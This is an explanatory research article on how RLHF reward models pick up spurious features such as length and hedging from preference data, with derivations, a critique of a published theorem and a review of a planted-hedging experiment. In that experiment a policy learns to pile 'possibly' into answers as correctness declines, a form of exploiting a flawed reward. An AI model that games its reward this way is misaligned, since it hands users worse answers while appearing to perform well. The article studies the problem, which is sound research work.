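# How reward models learn spurious features from mixed preference data

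## Preference data, reward models and secondary signals

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which developers treat as a measure of how good the response is. They need one because most of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, cannot be written as a formula. People can compare answers, however, so someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two responses and the mark form a preference pair. Developers collect tens of thousands of pairs, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

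Researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten for practical reasons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in synthetic tests.

The preference labels used in RLHF do not always come from human annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets, each labelled differently. Human annotators labelled WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions. A StackExchange set takes its labels from upvotes. In the third, RLCD, a language model writes both responses. It writes one of them under an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, and that response is labelled as the worse one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data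 as noisy and often based on language models' judgments.

### From a comparison to a score

The usual link between comparisons and scores comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability that $A$ beats $B$ a logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

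Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives $A$ a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who wins.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ until the observed labels are as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response $w$ and rejected response $l$, the loss is

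$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big).$$

The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and the pairs the model ranks in the wrong order affect its parameters most. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

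The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to each score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Whatever the two responses have in common also cancels out, but the model can lower the loss by using any difference that helps predict the winner, whether or not that difference reflects quality.

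The usual format, one preferred and one rejected response, also has no place for the verdict "equally good". Christiano and colleagues let raters call two video clips equal and gave each clip half the label, so that equal scores fit the label best. Without that option, raters who see no difference in quality have to choose by chance or by some other property. This is probably not rare. When the researchers on the 2019 language-model work chose the best of four samples, they agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

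### From a score to a policy

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to raise its average score. They also charge it for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting model would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves some variety in the output, keeps the text coherent, and stops the policy from straying to responses on which the reward model is no longer valid.

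The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces that response about seven times as often as the other. This ratio is the same whether the 0.2 points came from accuracy or from wording, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model overall, regardless of which property earned the reward.

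Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this solution to express the reward as $\beta \log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can then apply the same logistic loss directly to the policy's probabilities, without training a separate reward model.

### One label, several explanations

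The primary objective is the quality that the designers want rewarded, for example a correct answer. A secondary signal is any other property that helps to predict the labels, and it is a spurious feature if the designers do not want it to influence the reward. Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and four possible responses:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The capital is Canberra. | The capital is possibly Canberra. |
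| Wrong | The capital is Sydney. | The capital is possibly Sydney. |

Suppose an annotator, comparing answers to a question about Australia's capital, prefers "possibly Canberra" to "Sydney". The annotator could be favoring the correct answer or the cautious wording. Let the reward model's score be $a$ points for being correct plus $b$ points for hedging. The loss on this pair depends only on the sum $a+b$, so $a=2, b=0$ fits exactly as well as $a=0, b=2$. A thousand more labels on pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

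Other pairs separate the two. Comparing plain Canberra with plain Sydney depends on $a$ alone. Comparing plain Canberra with hedged Canberra depends on $b$ alone. This second pair is a tie, meaning its two responses are equally good by the primary objective. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) defines ties in much the same way, as pairs with identical "core" features and different spurious ones. Comparing plain Canberra with hedged Sydney depends on $a-b$, which sets the two properties against each other. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted responses into these four groups for its experiment on hedging.

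Real data resemble the ambiguous pair to varying degrees. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal inference problem. If two properties of a response always occur together, no number of labels can separate their effects, but if they only occur together very often, their effects can in principle be separated with a lot of data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) likewise holds that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

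### Three routes into the data

Secondary signals get into preference data by direct labelling, by an average difference between winners and losers, or by correlation with quality.

In direct labelling, someone picks the winner of certain pairs by the secondary signal. Viswanathan and colleagues did this deliberately in 10 or 20 per cent of their pairs, where both responses were equally correct and only the hedging decided the label. That percentage is the mixture share, the fraction of pairs whose label expresses the secondary signal and not the primary objective. Labels can also follow different criteria when no one has planted a secondary signal. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged one subset for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, so the criterion behind a label depends on the subset. Annotators can also disagree about what counts. Yuan, Wang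 and colleagues (2026) observe in *PrefMoE*, a paper on robot control, that a single reward model fitted to conflicting annotators has to average incompatible signals.

Preferred responses can have more of some property, on average, than rejected ones even if every label follows quality. Always choosing the longer response picks the preferred one in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of StackExchange pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs, according to Singhal and colleagues. RLCD may have the highest figure because its preferred and rejected responses come from different instructions, though the percentages don't establish that. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a control set of 1,000 pairs in which preferred responses average 138.5 tokens (word fragments) and 6.05 hedge words, against 107.2 and 4.43 for rejected ones. The preferred response has an exclamation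 mark in 41 per cent of the pairs and the rejected response never does, so a reward model could identify the preferred response in those pairs from punctuation alone.

Another property correlates with quality when pairs with a larger gap in quality also tend to have a larger gap in that property. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that a complete answer usually needs some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct. They also report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following across UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response on both.

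This correlation can exist with no average difference. Suppose that in half the pairs the winner is far better and 50 words longer, and in the other half it is slightly better and 50 words shorter. Winners and losers then have the same average length, and the longer response wins half the time, but the length gap is still correlated with the quality gap. For this reason, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, treat the average difference and the correlation as separate mechanisms, which they call mean spurious bias and correlation leakage. Let $\Delta s$ be the winner's value of the spurious feature minus the loser's, and $\Delta q$ the same difference in quality. The mean bias is a nonzero $\mathbb{E}[\Delta s]$, and the leakage comes from a nonzero $\mathbb{E}[\Delta s\,\Delta q]$.

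In real data the routes overlap. If annotators choose the hedged response in a tenth of the pairs because it hedges, winners will probably hedge more on average. If longer answers tend to be better, winners will tend to be longer. The figure of 55.7 per cent for WebGPT could therefore arise because annotators like length, because they like content that happens to need length, or because of a quirk in how someone assembled the pairs. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add the hedging or padding to a response, hold everything else fixed, and ask for the label again. The label can change if annotators reward the feature directly, but it stays the same if the feature is only correlated with quality.

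### What "spurious" means

Annotators often do care about features that are called spurious. Moya and colleagues give the example of annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses at the same quality of content, and they call such features spurious because the designers do not want them to determine the policy's behaviour. Their formal analysis makes a stricter assumption, that changing a spurious feature while holding the others fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. This assumption fits a feature that merely accompanies quality, but not direct labelling, where changing the feature changes the label. Their theorems therefore apply less cleanly to a dataset in which annotators rewarded hedging for its own sake.

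The same feature can be wanted in one context and unwanted in another. Singhal and colleagues allow that optimizing for length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the right degree of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing. "Possibly" is a defect in an answer about the capital of Australia but may be the honest word in an answer about an uncertain diagnosis. Truthfulness and instruction-following are correlated in UltraFeedback, just as length and quality might be, but most designers would want both, in which case neither is spurious.

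Statistics of the preference data therefore cannot show which features are spurious. The designers have to decide, and their decision also determines which pairs count as ties. If they want brevity for its own sake, two correct answers of different lengths are not tied, and the reward model should score the shorter one higher.

### Origins of the concern

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues successfully used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, with feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language. They used 60,000 comparisons to train summarizers, which mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.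 The models may also have copied because copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying.

A related problem had also turned up in rewards learned without preferences. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward of Atari games from the screen. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network attended most consistently to the score display, and its predictions became noisy when the researchers removed the score. A policy trained on the noisy predictions still did comparably well on the true reward, so a reward function can rely on the wrong feature without harming the policy trained on it.

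*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gave the name "reward misidentification" to cases where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well, but a policy that optimizes it performs poorly on the true reward. The paper distinguishes causal features, which influence the true reward, from nuisance features, which may correlate with causal features through a shared cause or biased data collection.

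For language models, length became the standard example. Several groups had noticed that responses grow longer after RLHF and mostly attributed this to the reinforcement learning algorithm. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested changes at each stage of RLHF and traced the growth mainly to the reward models.

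## Theory: when a reward model gives weight to both signals

Suppose a reward model scores a response linearly, with $a$ points per unit of quality and $b$ points per unit of some spurious feature. A few averages over the preference pairs then determine both weights, at least approximately. Moya and colleagues derived formulas for these weights in DPO, and the same formulas cover an ordinary reward model, which is the case $\beta = 1$ with no reference model.

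### The linearized optimum

Write $q$ for quality and $s$ for the spurious feature. As before, $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$ are the winner's values minus the loser's. The winner's lead is

$$z = \beta\,(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s),$$

and the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Each training step changes $a$ in proportion to $(1-\sigma(z))\,\Delta q$ and $b$ in proportion to $(1-\sigma(z))\,\Delta s$. The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong winner.

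The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is nonlinear, which rules out a general formula for the best weights. Near $z=0$ it is almost linear, with $1-\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 for leads of up to one point and below 0.12 for leads of up to two. Moya and colleagues call the range of small leads the local regime. It covers early training and pairs whose responses get similar scores.

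With the straight line in place of the curve, the average update is zero when

$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[\Delta q^2] & \mathbb{E}[\Delta q\,\Delta s]\\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta q\,\Delta s] & \mathbb{E}[\Delta s^2]\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a\\ b\end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb{E}[\Delta q]\\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta s]\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left holds the second moments, which are the average products of feature differences. The vector on the right holds the average differences between winners and losers. Ordinary least squares gives the same equation if the target is a lead of $z = 2$ for every winner, so the linearized reward model is a regression with a constant target.

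Solving for the spurious weight gives

$$b = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta s] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta q\,\Delta s]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta q]}{D},$$

where $D$ is the determinant of the matrix and is positive unless one difference is always the same multiple of the other. The product containing $\mathbb{E}[\Delta s]$ is the mean spurious bias. The product containing $\mathbb{E}[\Delta q\,\Delta s]$ is the correlation leakage. With many features the numbers become blocks of a matrix, but the structure stays the same.

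If winners and losers have the same average amount of a spurious feature, the minus sign means that a positive correlation between the feature and quality produces a negative weight. Moya and colleagues' description of leakage, as weight meant for quality leaking into spurious features, suggests a positive weight instead. In the earlier example, half the winners are far better and 50 words longer, and the other half are slightly better and 50 words shorter. If the quality gaps are 3 and 1, length is counted in units of 50 words, and $\beta=1$, the solution is $a=1$ and $b=-1$. The reward model therefore deducts a point for every 50 extra words, and every winner leads by exactly two points.

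A positive weight requires

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta s]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta q]} > \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta q\,\Delta s]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta q^2]},$$

assuming that winners are better on average. The right-hand side is the amount of the feature that normally comes with a unit of quality, so winners need more of the feature than their better quality would predict.

### Does the spurious weight arise "generically"?

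The main theorem of Moya and colleagues is that if either the mean bias or the correlation is nonzero, the optimum "generically" gives the spurious features nonzero weight. A footnote defines "generically" as for all problem instances outside a set of measure zero. If someone picked the averages in the formula at random, the two products would have no chance of cancelling exactly, just as a random point on a map has no chance of falling on a given line.

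Nobody picks the averages at random, though. Annotators choose the winners, and the winners determine the averages. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model on quality alone. For an unlabelled pair whose first response is better by $d_q$, they choose the first response with probability $\sigma(k\,d_q)$, where $k$ measures how reliably they notice quality. For small gaps this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta q] \approx \tfrac{k}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta q^2], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta s] \approx \tfrac{k}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta q\,\Delta s].$$

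Substituting these into the formula for $b$ makes the two products equal, so the spurious weight is zero. The quality weight is $k/\beta$. If the feature correlates with quality, winners also have more of it on average. Both of the theorem's conditions then hold, but the reward model still gives the feature no weight.

This result also holds without the straight-line approximation. The logistic loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the annotators' actual ones. Weights of $k/\beta$ and 0 make them equal, and since the loss is convex, no other weights do as well unless the two features are perfectly collinear.

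This is a difficulty for the theorem because Moya and colleagues assume that annotators ignore spurious features, whose true weights they set to zero. If the annotators also follow the Bradley–Terry model and quality is observed exactly, the data always fall in the exceptional set. Moya and colleagues note that the theory depends only on the feature statistics and does not require Bradley–Terry annotators. The theorem is correct on that reading, but it does not establish whether annotators who care only about quality would produce the required statistics.

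In the appendix on linear models, the labels in the basic dataset depend on the full feature difference, and the true weight vector has both causal and spurious parts. The simulated annotators therefore respond directly to the spurious features, so a reward model that gives those features weight has learned the annotators' preferences accurately.

Another experiment in the same appendix compares three ways of generating data. Each uses five causal and five spurious features, 10,000 training pairs and 30 repetitions.

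| Source of the pairs | Spurious weights over 15,000 training steps |
|---|---|
| Random differences with a nonzero mean, no annotator | Approach the formula's prediction |
| Annotators respond to both kinds of feature, which are independent | End above the prediction, and match it after a correction for large leads |
| Annotators respond to quality only, and the spurious features correlate with it | Overshoot, then drift down, ending above the prediction |

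The claim about annotators has to be tested on the dataset whose annotators respond only to quality, because the data without an annotator can only be used to check the algebra. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch on this dataset to leads that grew beyond the local regime, but one would also expect a weight to rise and then fall if its final value is zero. Suppose quality and a spurious feature each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the annotators' true weights are 1 and 0. Under gradient descent on the linearized loss, the spurious weight rises to 0.19, when the quality weight is 0.62. It then falls back to zero as the quality weight approaches 1. The spurious weight rises at first because the first steps follow the average differences, which favour both features. The spurious feature becomes redundant only once the model has given quality most of its proper weight.

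### What prevents the cancellation

The simplest cause is that annotators respond to the feature. If they prefer a longer answer to an equally good shorter one, winners are longer than their quality predicts, and $b$ becomes positive even if length and quality are unrelated.

Quality may also be hard for the reward model to assess. The model can easily detect a text's length but may be unable to check a proof or a historical claim. A feature that correlates with quality then adds information that the model's direct estimate of quality lacks.

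Keep the same two features, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let annotators respond only to true quality, but give the model a noisy reading of it. As long as the labels depend on quality only weakly, the reward weights are proportional to the weights in a regression of true quality on the two things that the model can see:

| Variance of the noise | Weight on the reading of quality | Weight on the spurious feature |
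|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the noise in the reading of quality varies as much as quality, the spurious feature gets two thirds as much weight as the reading, although no annotator looked at the feature. This weighting is right for the training data, where the combined score has a correlation of 0.76 with true quality, compared with 0.71 for the noisy reading alone. If the feature later becomes unrelated to quality, the combined score's correlation drops to 0.64, and if the relation reverses, it drops to 0.50.

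Several published experiments work this way. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues generated labels from a hidden utility and never from the spurious features. However, the core features are noisy measures of that utility, and in the training data the spurious features track it with equal signal strength. A linear model trained on 1,000 such pairs agreed with the simulated annotator on 86.0 per cent of similar pairs, and on 71.0 per cent once the spurious features carried no information. In another task from the same paper, a language model chooses between hotels. Each hotel's true utility includes a random component that its written profile omits, but fields such as building age and lobby size usually track the full utility. A model that uses lobby size therefore gains information about utility that the price, distance and star rating do not contain.

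In the neural-network experiment in the earlier paper by Moya and colleagues, the model also received noisy readings of a hidden quality, scrambled together with the spurious features. The trained network was about 70 percentage points more accurate on pairs whose spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted.

Regularization and short training can produce a spurious weight even when the model measures quality exactly. A ridge penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss, which penalizes one large weight more than two moderate ones. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a penalty of $\lambda=0.05$ with $\beta=1$ lowers the quality weight from 1 to 0.80 and raises the spurious weight from 0 to 0.08. Stopping training early has a similar effect because the spurious weight has not yet fallen.

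This may explain a result from Moya and colleagues, who generated labels from the causal features alone. The model's accuracy on pairs with reversed spurious features levelled off just below chance, even with 50,000 training pairs. Without constraints, that much data should have driven the spurious weights close to zero. The ridge penalty was tiny (0.0001), but training also capped the overall size of the weight vector at 1. If the annotators' own weights were larger than that, the cap would have caused the model to compensate by putting weight on the correlated spurious features.

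The pattern of label errors also matters. In the example where the reward model penalized length, the labels always favored the better response, whereas a Bradley–Terry annotator would make some mistakes, more often when the quality gap was small. Because those mistakes were missing, the linearized model used length to make the reward margins more equal across pairs. This cannot happen when the average gap in the spurious feature is proportional to the gap in quality, as it is for normally distributed features. The linearized cancellation then holds for any labelling rule based on quality alone.

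### How much weight a small share of labels gets

When some labels follow the secondary signal directly, the weight the reward model gives that signal depends on which pairs carry those labels, so a mixture share of 10 per cent does not necessarily give the signal 10 per cent of the weight.

Suppose each signal varies in a separate subset of the preference pairs. In 90 per cent of the pairs, the responses differ by one unit of quality and have the same amount of hedging. In the other 10 per cent, they are equally good but differ by one unit of hedging. Labels are equally reliable in both subsets. Each weight affects the loss on only one subset, so the two weights can be fitted independently. Without regularization, they have the same optimal value, so a unit of hedging raises the reward as much as a unit of quality. Given enough data, the same would be true if the split were 99 to 1.

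A ridge penalty restores some influence to the mixture share. For a subset with share $p$, the linearized weight at $\beta=1$ is proportional to $p/(p+4\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the ratios are:

| Primary to secondary pairs | No penalty | Ridge penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 80 to 20 | 1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Neither ratio comes near 9 to 1 or 4 to 1, and this remains true without the straight-line approximation. With the full logistic loss and labels that are correct three times out of four, the ratios are 2.6 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. Stopping training early has the same kind of effect as the penalty. The first training step changes the weights in the ratio 9 to 1, and the ratio falls towards 1 to 1 as training continues. Here regularization and early stopping limit the secondary signal's weight, whereas they gave it weight when the features were correlated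 and annotators judged only quality.

Now suppose instead that every pair differs in both quality and hedging, and that a random tenth of the labels follow hedging while the rest follow quality. In the local regime, the ratio of the quality weight to the hedging weight is then 9 to 1, whatever the correlation between the features. A small group of labels therefore has the most influence when it covers pairs that are equal on the primary objective. Viswanathan and colleagues planted their hedging labels on pairs of equally correct answers, which is much closer to the case of separate subsets than to this one.

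### Why more data from the same source does not help

The formula for $b$ contains only averages, so collecting more pairs in the same way makes the estimates more precise but doesn't change the values they converge to. If the true averages give $b = 0.29$, a larger dataset brings the fitted weight closer to 0.29.

To see what this costs at deployment, let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-likelihood that weights $\theta$ give to preferences on the deployment data. Let $\theta_Q$ be the best weights for that data, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ the weights that unlimited training data would produce, and $\hat\theta$ the weights fitted to $n$ training pairs. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall into two terms:

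$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The upper bound on the estimation term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, down to a small remainder from the ridge penalty. The shift term does not contain $n$.

A nonzero spurious weight does no damage by itself. If the statistics of quality stay the same between training data $P$ and deployment data $Q$, the objective changes, to first order, by

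$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,b\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta s] - \mathbb{E}_P[\Delta s]\big).$$

This is zero when preferred responses still exceed rejected ones in the feature by the same average amount as before. Suppose the reward model learns to reward hedging because safe answers in the training data tend to hedge. If safe and unsafe answers hedge equally at deployment, hedging no longer separates them on average, but differences in hedging still add noise to individual scores, so the model underrates direct, safe answers. If unsafe answers hedge more, hedging raises their scores relative to safe answers, and the model can rate them as safer. With several spurious features, the result depends on their combined effect, since one may reverse while another stays useful.

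In a summary for lay readers, Moya and colleagues conclude that more training data does not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes. This holds whenever the spurious weight at the optimum is nonzero. In the exact-reading case, that weight is zero, so any spurious weight in the fitted model comes from chance, unfinished training or a constraint. More data removes the part due to chance. Developers could tell the cases apart by fitting the reward model to growing samples and checking whether the spurious weight shrinks or settles, although a penalty or a cap can also make it settle.

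Pairs of a different kind can change the averages themselves. Suppose developers add ties that differ in the spurious feature and pick each winner at random. On average, these pairs raise $\mathbb{E}[\Delta s^2]$ relative to the other averages, which brings $b$ closer to zero.

### When the second signal is another group's objective

The mathematics does not require the second signal to be a defect. In HH-RLHF, some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the designers want both. Annotators may also want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's circumstances, the instructions they received or the situation they had in mind.

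Pooling is harmless when preferences are weak. If every pair differs in both features, the reward model's weights are then the average of the groups' weights, as in the 9 to 1 result, and a group that cares twice as much has twice the influence. This doesn't hold for strong preferences, because a label records only which response the annotator chose. Once an annotator is almost certain to choose one response, a preference ten times stronger hardly changes the label.

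Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that preference learning in general ranks responses by their Borda count. Under this eighteenth-century voting rule, an option earns one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it, and the option with the most points in total wins. Let $u(y,z)$ be the utility of response $y$ in hidden context $z$. A designer who wanted to maximize average welfare would rank responses by $\mathbb{E}_z[u(y,z)]$. Preference learning ranks them by

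$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(y,z))\big],$$

where $F_z(u)$ is the share of alternatives with utility at or below $u$ in context $z$. For roughly normal utilities $F_z$ is S-shaped, so it flattens out at the extremes and underweights very good and very bad outcomes. In their example, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which are US federal grants for students in financial need, and the learned reward gives that information too little weight.

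The Borda count can also go against a majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned decision rules, notes that it may pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But every annotator prefers B to C, so B wins 70 per cent of the time against a randomly chosen rival, while A wins only 60 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons scores B at 1.55, A at 1.24 and C at 0. Without C, which no annotator ranks first, A scores higher than B. The order of the two leading responses therefore depends on which other responses the developers include.

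The analogy with voting has limits. Dai and Fleisig (2024), cited in the survey, object that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast structured space and the model changes while developers collect the data. Unlike a vote count, a reward model also has to score responses that nobody compared.

Designers want the second signal to have zero weight if it is an artefact. But when the data has hidden context, the signal may be another group's objective, and zero weight would ignore that group's preferences. A pair that one group considers a tie may also be an important choice for the other. Designers could instead give the reward model the missing context, such as which instructions the annotator followed, so that it no longer has to fit one score to both groups. They would still have to decide how to combine the groups' preferences, which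 pooling the data otherwise does by Borda count.

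## Experiments with a secondary signal planted in the data

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows how many labels follow a secondary signal, so it is hard to tell why a reward model favours hedged or long answers. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by planting the signal themselves. They choose a feature, decide which pairs it appears in and how the labels depend on it, then train a reward model on the data.

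### Hedging in a tenth or a fifth of the pairs

Viswanathan and colleagues planted hedging in data about following instructions. Their prompts come from RLVR-IFeval, a public collection of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. The check settles which responses are correct, so no annotator's taste enters the labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, wrote the responses. The researchers then sorted them into the same four groups as the answers about Australia's capital, counting words such as "possibly" and "maybe" as hedging:

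| | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | A | C |
| Fails the instruction | B | D |

In a primary pair, one response is correct and the other is incorrect, and the label favours the correct one. In a secondary pair, the two responses are equally correct, but one is hedged and the other is confident (C and A, or D and B), and the label favours the hedged one. One dataset has 90 per cent primary pairs and 10 per cent secondary pairs, and the other has 80 per cent primary and 20 per cent secondary.

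The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to each dataset, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained policies on the two rewards using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They did three runs for each setting.

With both reward models, the policy's correctness rose at first and then fell during training. It fell more with the 80/20 data, where the policy also came to use hedging words heavily. The hedging never became blatant with the 90/10 data.

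One test prompt is a riddle about something easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 32 training steps on the 80/20 reward, the policy answered "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". By step 64 it was also hedging the riddle's premises, with "hard to get out of possibly". By step 112 it attached "possibly" to nearly every statement, including "you can guess possibly due to". The riddle illustrates the growth in hedging better than the loss of correctness, because the policy still answers casino at all three steps.

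Viswanathan and colleagues do not test why correctness eventually falls, but correctness has an upper limit, while a policy can keep adding hedging words. A response either follows the instruction or doesn't, and the starting model already scores 77.5 on IFEval, a standard test of this ability. Once all the sampled responses to a prompt follow the instruction, their scores differ only because of hedging and other incidental features, which GRPO then reinforces. Eventually the extra words probably start to break instructions, for example by exceeding a word limit.

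### How large was the reward for hedging?

Viswanathan and colleagues write that their reward models encode correctness and hedging "in varying proportions", but they don't report those proportions. They could have measured them by scoring fresh responses from the four groups. The average score gap between A and B would give the reward for being correct, and the gap between C and A would give the reward for hedging. Without these numbers, the experiment links the share of hedging labels to the policy's behaviour but doesn't show how much the reward models reward each trait.

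The linear model gives a rough idea of what to expect. Correctness and hedging vary in separate pairs here, which is the case where a small share of labels can earn a large weight. The labels also contain no errors. With error-free labels the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never settle and their ratio depends on the length of training. If each property varies by one unit in its own pairs, gradient descent takes the weight $w$ for a subset with share $p$ to the solution of

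$$w + e^{w} = 1 + p\,t,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The ratio of the correctness weight to the hedging weight is then:

| Training time $t$ | 90/10 data | 80/20 data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

On this calculation, hedging in the 90/10 data earns between a fifth and two thirds as much reward as following the instruction. The real figure may well be higher, because "possibly" looks the same in every response, whereas to judge correctness the network has to work out what each prompt requires. Viswanathan and colleagues also expect hedging to be easier to learn and exploit.

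### Limits of the hedging design

No pair differs in both correctness and hedging, so the correlation term in the formula for the spurious weight is zero. The experiment therefore tests only direct labelling, not whether a reward model would learn to reward hedging because careful answers tend to hedge.

The paper's description of the primary pairs is also inconsistent. It states that neither response contains hedging or intensifiers (words like "very" and "absolutely"), but it lists the pairs as A/B or C/D, and C and D are the hedged groups. Most likely, the two responses in a primary pair match in their use of hedging and intensifiers. This matters because a policy late in training writes mostly hedged responses. If the data included C/D pairs, the reward model could learn from examples of correct and incorrect hedged text. Otherwise, it had to extrapolate, and some of the fall in correctness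 could come from its scoring hedged responses badly.

The experiment did not include a reward model trained only on primary pairs. Policies often get worse when they train for a long time on an imperfect reward, so some decline might have appeared without any hedging labels. However, the decline was larger with the larger share of hedging labels, and a policy trained on a coarsened version of the same scores hedged less without losing correctness, which suggests that the hedging contributed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses and was the starting point for both the reward models and the policies, and GRPO was the only training algorithm, so the size of the effect may be specific to that combination.

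### Features that accompany correct answers

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) study the correlated case, which the hedging data leave out. They planted features that coincide with correctness in either 10 or 90 per cent of the pairs. These percentages are the share of pairs in which the planted feature marks the correct response, not mixture shares, and the labels favour the correct response in every pair. In one setting, correct answers contain a date and incorrect ones don't.

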